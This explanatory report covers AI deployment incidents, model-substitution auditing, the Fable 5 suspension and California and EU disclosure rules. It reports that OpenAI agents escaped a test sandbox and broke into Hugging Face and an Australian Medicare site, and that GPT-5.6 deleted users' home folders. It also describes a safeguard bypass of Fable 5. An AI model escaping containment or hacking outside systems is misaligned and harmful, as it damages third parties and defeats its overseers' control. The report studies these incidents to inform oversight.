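The reduction in reasoning effort was deliberate. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that "medium" was much faster and only slightly less capable, so Anthropic made it the default. Anthropic told users about this in the product, but they soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change.

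The change of 26 March contained a bug. If someone left a session idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to reduce the processing needed to resume. Instead, it did so at every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The deletions probably also used up customers' allowances faster, because the service had to reprocess more of each conversation.

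Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only after an hour's pause, which an automated test is unlikely to include. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Once engineers started looking for the bug, they took more than a week to confirm its cause.

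Because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words. It had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding any harm. After complaints, it ran a broader set of tests. One of these, which already existed but had not been run in time, showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction immediately.

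Customers were unhappy with Anthropic's explanation as well as with Claude Code itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some suspected the company of saving scarce computing power, which Anthropic denied.

Outside measurements of the decline are hard to interpret. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. Veracode, another security company, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its coding tasks, but the older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51%. Veracode's figures are little help in judging whether Claude got worse that spring, and the two companies may have measured quite different things.

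Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same build as customers. It also promised gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude less capable, with "soak periods" in which a change runs for a while before reaching more people. A gradual rollout might have exposed the lower reasoning effort sooner. To detect the bug in idle sessions, engineers would also have had to compare only sessions with a long pause, because the many unaffected sessions would otherwise have diluted the difference.

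#### Deleted files

Some faults are obvious to the person affected but too rare to show up in an average. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex, according to its employee Thibault Sottiaux (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions happened most often when people had given Codex full access to their computer without a sandbox, which normally limits what an agent can change. The model would try to redefine the setting that identifies the user's home folder, to use a temporary folder, and then delete the real home folder by mistake.

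GPT-5.6's limited preview may have included few people who ran agents this way. For this kind of fault, a few detailed reports were more useful than a satisfaction score from a million conversations.

### How outsiders can detect a changed model

When an answer seems worse, a customer cannot tell from that answer alone whether the model changed or the last few prompts were difficult. To find out, the customer has to compare the range of answers the model gives now with the range it gave before.

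Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. They were interested in companies that host open-weight models, which may compress a model to save money, fine-tune it or add a watermark without telling customers. The test goes roughly like this:

1. Run a trusted copy of the model and collect several answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Send the same prompts to the service and collect its answers.
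3. Calculate how similar the answers are within each group and between the two groups.
4. Shuffle all the answers between the groups many times and repeat the calculation. If the real groups differ more than almost all of the shuffled ones, the service is probably running something different.

The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

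Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two answers from the service, E is the average, and k measures how similar two answers are. For k, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two texts match.

Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The trusted copy answers yes 70% of the time and the service does so 50% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy then match 58% of the time, two from the service match 50% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. MMD² is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08. If the two behaved identically, MMD² would be zero apart from chance variation.

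With an average of about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for one or two of those. The test detects any change in the distribution of answers, so the 11 endpoints were not necessarily worse.

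#### Cheaper and harder-to-evade tests

Testing every service repeatedly in this way is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which requests a single token and records the probabilities the model assigned to its possible choices. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the method compares averages. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only where the provider returns those probabilities, and many do not.

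A provider could cheat by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to make the auditor's requests harder to recognise. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that substitution is hard to detect from text alone when a provider uses a compressed version of the same model or replaces the model for only some requests.

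#### Which of these faults a test would have caught

Anthropic's misrouting had much the same effect as replacing a model for only some requests. If a fault affects a share *s* of requests, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) shrinks to *s* times its full size, and the number of answers needed to detect the fault grows roughly with 1/*s*². In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, an outsider would have needed about 39 times as many answers as for a complete swap. At the original 0.8%, it would have taken more than 15,000 times as many. The output corruption was much easier to spot, because one Thai word in an English answer was enough to reveal it.

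Claude and GPT models are harder to check, because only the labs and their chosen hosts have a trusted copy to compare against. Customers can only use answers they collected earlier as a baseline, which will include the fault if it had already begun. Even so, a daily test would probably have caught Google's redirect of the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers made a similar comparison by hand in that case, but only after the damage had started.

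Even a perfect test of the API would have missed the faults in Claude Code. A test run through Claude Code with the default settings could have detected the lower reasoning effort, but it would have missed the idle-session bug unless the tester had waited an hour between messages.

### Incidents before any customer release

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during the company's own training and evaluation, so no customer test could have caught these incidents. The people affected were not users of an unfinished model and had not agreed to take part in a trial.

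#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the solutions. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI was running both models with fewer refusals and without the classifiers that ordinary customers get. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

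According to OpenAI's technical report, as relayed in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one of the company's teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The alarm came the day after OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6.

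Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* summarises the dates OpenAI later gave in a conference talk. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, began investigating its own agents' escape on 19 July, and realised on 20 July that the two incidents were the same. By then Hugging Face had cancelled the stolen credentials.

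Accounts differ on how much OpenAI noticed by itself. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. Both accounts could be partly right, since the timeline shows that OpenAI found the activity in its own systems, but three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

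In June, METR offered reassurance that OpenAI would notice something worse than cheating. OpenAI's staff did notice something worse that month, but they misjudged how serious it was. The incident weakens METR's reassurance, although the research prototype caused most of the damage.

#### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI found the other incident by searching old records. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or personal information.

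OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the Australian agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September, using an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear until nine days after it was sent.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Neither OpenAI's monitoring at the time nor the agency raised an alarm that anyone acted on, and without the later review the breach might have stayed unknown.

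#### A stage before the limited preview

OpenAI published reports of six more incidents on 17 September, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

Restricting who can use a preview does not limit what the model can reach while the lab trains and tests it, often with fewer safeguards than customers will get. A release plan that begins with the first partner therefore omits a period when an agent can already harm outsiders. The lab cannot rely on complaints during this period, because a victim who detects an attack may not know which company to contact.

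By November OpenAI had begun to describe this earlier period as part of the same process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for each stage: sandboxes to contain models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring before employees use them widely, and protection against misuse once they reach the public. In the research stage, a sandbox with little outside access corresponds to a small canary, and an alarm at which staff must halt the test corresponds to a stopping rule. OpenAI had both a sandbox and an alarm in June, but its on-call staff were free to let the evaluation continue.

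## Taking a released model back

OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had the previous version and ran the model on servers it controlled. Taking back a whole model is harder, since several companies may be hosting it and customers may have built products on it. A lab has milder options than a full shutdown, but most work only if the lab has prepared for them.

### The range of corrections

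*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a lab can do when it discovers a danger in a model already in use. It lists five corrections: limiting who can use the model, how much they can use it, what it can do, and what it may be used for, or shutting it down. It treats rollback mainly as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service. The table lists rollback separately because OpenAI and Anthropic have both used it on its own.

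| Correction | Example | What the lab needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban an account, or keep only approved customers | A way to identify users, and a list of approved ones |
| Limit volume | Cap the number of prompts per hour | A count of each account's use |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the model's memory of a conversation | Filters and settings that staff can change quickly |
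| Restrict uses | Bar high-stakes applications | Terms that allow it, and knowledge of what customers do |
| Roll back | Return everyone to the previous model | An older version that is still ready to run and lacks the fault |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market | Control of every copy, and a fallback for customers |

A lab can combine these measures. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for example, the lab could keep the model running for a few safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it fixed the problem.

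O'Brien and colleagues want labs to decide in advance what evidence will trigger a correction and who may order one. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model starts misbehaving between 1 and 2 a.m., while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The staff on duty shut it down because the written plan authorizes them to. Some corrections have to be automatic, since a filter is useless once the dangerous text has reached the user. But if automatic shutdowns are too sensitive, the lab will sometimes withdraw a sound model and disrupt its customers.

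A lab that has promised a customer a minimum uptime may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts make exceptions for emergencies. Contracts should also require partners that hold a copy of the weights to withdraw a model when the lab does.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, on the orders of the US government, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models three days after releasing them. Fable 5 was open to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

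| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | The government's directive arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for every customer |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 begins to return worldwide |

#### How a rule about foreigners affected everyone

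The directive was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any "foreign persons" could use either model, and gave the company less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Under US export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" even if nothing leaves the country.

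Anthropic suspended access for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality as requests arrived. An internet address usually gives a rough location, but it does not show whether the user is a US citizen. Blocking a country, as OpenAI once did with Italy, would have been easier.

Many requests also come from other companies' software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a foreign employee might reach a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool, an autonomous agent or any system that forwards prompts. Even if Anthropic had checked the nationality of everyone who logged in to Claude, it would not have known who was making those requests.

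The government had ordered a restriction on users, but Anthropic lacked the identity checks to enforce it, so shutdown was the only sure way to comply that evening. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Mythos 5 returned first, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It probably helped that Anthropic had always released Mythos to named organisations, which are easier to approve than millions of individual users.

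#### The reported bypass

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials feared that hostile users could do the same and use the hacking skills that Fable shares with Mythos. But Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity, Gizmodo reported. Before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites.

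Anthropic objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow because it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

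Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome. If the results are correct, the output Amazon obtained gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The tests do not rule out that a similar trick would have worked on a more dangerous request.

Anthropic addresses that worry with what it calls a "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past them still reaches only low-risk work. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass fell within this margin. On 30 June it wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, although it had earlier warned that someone probably would eventually.

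Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces the disagreement to two standards. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if the model gives an adversary something new, which spares companies restrictions that achieve little. Under the second, a dangerous ability is enough reason to restrict a model, whether or not other models have it. This lets a government act before the ability has spread, when acting can still help, but the standard could apply to nearly every leading model.

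The facts were also in dispute. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern.

Lawyers disagreed about the order as well. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, set out the government's best case: if officials believe a bypass could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether export rules apply to a model at all, since they cover the release of technology and the model's future outputs do not exist yet.

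The argument for caution is strongest in the first few days, before anyone has checked the evidence. It weakens over the rest of the nineteen days that Fable 5 was unavailable, because officials could have given the same prompts to older models and compared the results.

Neither side had an agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score four things:

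- how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. It might score higher on effort, because the prompt resembled an ordinary request to fix code. A lab and a government could use such a scale to agree in advance which scores justify a new filter and which justify a shutdown.

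#### Copilot and the clouds

Anthropic also had to withdraw the models from other companies' services. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026).

Copilot users also lost access to Fable 5. GitHub had begun rolling it out gradually only three days earlier, so it had probably never appeared in some eligible subscribers' menus. Companies whose administrators had not yet enabled it would have noticed no change.

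On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services and promised to return it to cloud platforms as quickly as possible. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a developer tested the model and found it working on Bedrock the same day. GitHub (2026) announced that day that it had re-enabled the model in Copilot.

#### What had changed when Fable returned

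Fable 5 came back under the same name but with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Days later, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that Fable restricted more coding tasks and refused basic biology questions. Customers who had tested the model between 9 and 12 June could no longer rely on those results to predict how often it would refuse requests.

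When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier may do little to stop an attacker from finding them. The classifier is more useful if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

Programmers who use Fable through Amazon Bedrock have to plan for refusals themselves. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* explains that a blocked request returns an HTTP success code, with a separate field marking the refusal. A program that checks only for errors could mistake a refusal for a finished answer.

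Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant bypasses, and computing power for tests. These promises go further than the voluntary process in the June executive order. On 30 June, Mythos 5's foreign partners were still waiting for access while Anthropic negotiated with the government to widen it.

The eventual remedy restricted one capability, a much smaller correction than the shutdown. Anthropic could not have offered it on the evening of 12 June because it first had to train the new classifier. It might have kept some customers online if it had already had a list of users whose nationality it had verified, or a switch that sent all security-related requests to an older model, though the government would have had to accept the switch.

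### Planned retirement

Providers usually withdraw an old model because newer ones are better or because they want to use their servers for something else. GitHub usually announces a retirement from Copilot about a month ahead and suggests a replacement. It calls the removal a "deprecation", a word other providers often use for the warning beforehand.

On 31 July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models on 1 September, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Individual subscribers on annual plans could keep Sonnet 4.6. Google still offered Gemini 3.1 Pro through its own service a month after the removal date, so a coding tool can drop a model that its lab still supports.

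Models often stay in Copilot for only a few months. GitHub's retirement history lists eighteen models removed between 23 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, including eight on 23 October. The table shows when four models first appeared in Copilot and when they were retired.

| Model | Arrived in Copilot | Retirement date | Time in Copilot | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 6 months | GPT-5.2 |
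| GPT-5-Codex | 23 September 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 5 months | GPT-5.2-Codex |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 15 April 2026 | 5 months | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 9 months | Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 or 5 |

GitHub soon retires the replacements too. When it removed OpenAI's o3 in October 2025, it suggested GPT-5, according to ITPro's *GitHub is scrapping some Claude, OpenAI, and Gemini models in Copilot*. It retired GPT-5 the following February and suggested GPT-5.2, then gave customers until about the start of June to stop using GPT-5.2. A team that followed this advice had to change models three times in a little over seven months, which helps explain why some companies want GitHub's long-term support models.

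#### What customers have to do

GitHub removes retired models itself, so administrators do not have to, but it advises customers to update any workflows and integrations that use them. For instance, if a saved instruction specifies GPT-5, the team needs to replace that with the name of another model. The team should also check that its prompts still work.

Companies that have turned off default enablement also have to switch on the replacement before the old model disappears.

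Sometimes a company retires a whole service, as GitHub did when it closed GitHub Models on 30 July 2026. Developers whose programs called models through it had to find another provider. Changing the model name was not enough, because the service's address had closed too.

Customers can use published retirement dates to plan for ordinary replacements, but they need a separate plan for a sudden withdrawal. On its page for Fable 5, AWS sets the model's end of life no earlier than 9 June 2027, a year after launch, and promises a "legacy" period of at least six months. But in June 2026, AWS had to withdraw the model three days after launch.

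### Why withdrawal gets harder over time

O'Brien and colleagues cite two early withdrawals that were fairly easy. Microsoft removed Tay, a chatbot that had begun producing abusive messages, after 16 hours. Meta removed Galactica, a science model that invented facts, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it.

Fable 5 was also available for three days at first, but it reached far more people through existing products. Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Even so, few companies could have rebuilt important systems around it in three days, and most still had the model they had used the week before. A shutdown six months later would probably have caused much more trouble.

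By the time a developer withdraws a model, a company may have tuned its prompts to it, trained staff to work with it and sold products that rely on it. The company may also have stopped maintaining the method it used before. Some users become attached to a model. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for more than a year when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o at the launch, then brought it back after users complained, according to Blockchain News.

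The lab's costs also grow. It may owe refunds, and customers who leave for a competitor during a shutdown may not return. A cautious lab could lose business to one that keeps a similarly dangerous model running. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will therefore become less willing to withdraw models as more products depend on them. They suggest that regulation or industry standards could reduce this pressure, and that a shared insurance fund, like those shipowners use, might cover some of a lab's losses.

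#### Choosing a fallback

A fallback model lets customers keep working and makes it easier for a lab to withdraw a released model. Opus 4.8 remained available throughout the Fable suspension, and Copilot users could choose models from several other labs.

Fallbacks are useful in ordinary failures too. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable's return, a fault at an outside provider caused errors in Copilot for about four and a half hours. On average, 1.4% of requests to Fable failed, with a peak of almost 31%. GitHub noted in *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) that users could avoid the problem by choosing another model or Auto.

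A company needs to approve and test a fallback model in advance, because doing so during an outage would be slow. If an administrator has blocked every alternative, developers cannot switch when their preferred model becomes unavailable. An alternative may also keep data for longer, accept only shorter inputs or fail a test that the company requires. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their internal policies, promises to customers and validation rules before redirecting work to another model.

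Greenberg Traurig also recommends reviewing aliases and routing rules, because a program might call a suspended model without naming it directly. A tool that automatically switches to the newest model could have moved to Fable on 9 June without its owner noticing, then stopped working on 12 June.

The fallback must also be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the model it replaces. An older model from the same lab would have been enough in June, when the order named only two models. It would not help if the lab's servers failed or a government restricted all of the lab's models. The older model might also share the fault that caused the withdrawal. In O'Brien and colleagues' case of the 1 a.m. failure, the lab offers no replacement for the faulty model until it has checked whether earlier versions behave the same way. For emergency services and other critical users, the last fallback may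 have to be ordinary software or a person.

### Released weights

All these corrections require someone to control access to the model, and a lab gives up that control when it publishes the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The lab can still stop distributing the weights and ask hosting companies to remove the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable on them.

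Large cloud companies still have some control over open models, since serving many users takes a lot of computing power. They could shut down a dangerous service on their own machines or help investigators identify who was running it. They have no such control over someone who runs a copy on private hardware.

In the Fable dispute, Anthropic said Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Moonshot has published the weights of the coding version, Kimi K2.7 Code. The US government could make Anthropic disable Fable in an evening, but no order to Moonshot could have recalled the copies of Kimi already on other people's computers.

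## Disclosure duties and responsibility at each stage

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card describing its tests and risks. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, reports that on 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch the company had published no card because it considered the model an "experimental" release. The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model. Rules that have since taken effect in California and the European Union define release by whether outsiders can use a model, regardless of its label.

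### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Critics accused Google of breaking promises to governments. In July 2023, Google and other labs promised the White House that they would publish a report on every significant public release more powerful than the existing frontier. Each report would cover safety evaluations, important limitations and the results of adversarial testing (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks, so the White House promise almost certainly covered it.

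Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argued that without a card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety evaluations. Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

The model card that followed, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" in Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He suggested that Google either had not finished testing or had decided to withhold results until all its users had the model. A Google spokesperson said any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". In the card, Google promised to publish a detailed technical report after the 2.5 models became generally available.

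The White House promise, as Fortune and Transformer quote it, sets no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still kept the promise. But it covers public releases and makes no exception for experimental ones. CCStartup's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports* (2025) reports that Google had told TechCrunch that safety and adversarial testing was complete. If so, the experimental label does not explain why Google could not publish the results.

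The critics have a stronger case on the Seoul commitment to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments help assess a model's risks. Reporters asked Google whether British or American government evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it did not answer. PauseAI notes that on 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card but did not name them. Google could have kept this commitment with one sentence, even if only to say that no government had taken part.

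Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, reports that the March model had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. As an early warning, Google sets these thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous. It responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The timing mattered because the public had been using the model for three weeks without a card that could have disclosed this result.

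In the update, Google also changed the model's name in the card from "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". This suggests that both labels referred to the same model, and that Google published the card when the label changed, although the model had stayed the same. The May model appears in the version of the card dated three days after that model's release. Google had repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests on the May model and relied on the March results for other severe risks.

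### What counts as release in California

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A lab that trains more efficiently could build a very capable model below that threshold, which the law would not cover.

Under SB 53, a lab deploys a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The definition has no criteria for price, number of users or release label. The only exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

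A lab must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every report covers basics such as the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions. A lab with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A lab can put all this in a model card. It may remove trade secrets and details that could harm security, but must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why.

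A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Programmers probably won't find out from the report how often a model writes insecure code or deletes files, unless the lab volunteers that information.

Labs must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

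- someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights without permission, and a person is killed or injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the lab loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured
- a model deceives its own lab to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and so materially raises catastrophic risk

The lab must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so customers will usually see only the anonymised annual summary that the office must produce from 2027.

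On the published facts, most faults that users of coding tools have complained about would not qualify. Anthropic's routing bug and GPT-5.6's deletion of home folders harmed customers, but nobody reported an injury, or damage close to the scale the law requires. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking evaluation that was not meant to provoke deception, so whether the incident qualifies would depend on whether they deceived OpenAI and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe.

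California also requires some disclosure before any outsider has access to a model. Large labs must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential too.

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a missing report or incident notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without independent checks on what labs report, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. The criticism is reasonable, since a regulator who reads a lab's summary of its own tests has little chance of noticing what the lab left out. The law does protect employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report violations, which gives the state another way to learn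 of them.

### Placing a model on the European market

The EU's AI Act calls release "placing on the market". According to the law firm Freshfields, a lab does this when it first supplies a model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if customers pay nothing. The European Commission's examples include offering the model through an API or a cloud service and copying it onto a customer's computers. Free public access to an "experimental" model would therefore usually count.

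The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in a European Commission (2025) consultation document, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the duties can still apply to a model used only internally if it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. These interpretations come from guidelines that steer enforcement but are not legally binding, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* points out.

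The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the detailed duties for the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Labs can sign the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. A lab that signs must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. In the report, the lab must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe each version of the model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires.

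The Code allows a lab to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the lab is acting in good faith and the lab promptly sends an interim version. Before these rules applied, Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card 16 business days after release, one day later than this extension would have allowed.

The public may see much less than the AI Office does. A lab has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The EU's rule gives a regulator more evidence than California's does, but it gives customers a less definite right to a public document.

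A Model Report can also go out of date. If a lab deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier justification, it must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the change. New tools or a new kind of product can require an update even when the weights stay the same.

The EU's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

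### How fast a lab must report an incident

The Code sets shorter deadlines than California does for some incidents, and it covers harm that is less extreme. New York will add a third set of deadlines on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
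| New York, from 2027 | Qualifying safety incident | 72 hours after the lab identifies it |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the lab learns that its model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

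Under the Code, a lab must also report if it has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm. It then has to update the authorities at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The Code covers serious harm to mental health, so a lab might have to report that a flattering model had worsened a user's illness. California's law would probably not cover such a case. Neither would require a report merely because a model had begun writing worse code.

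### New York's law and the White House accord

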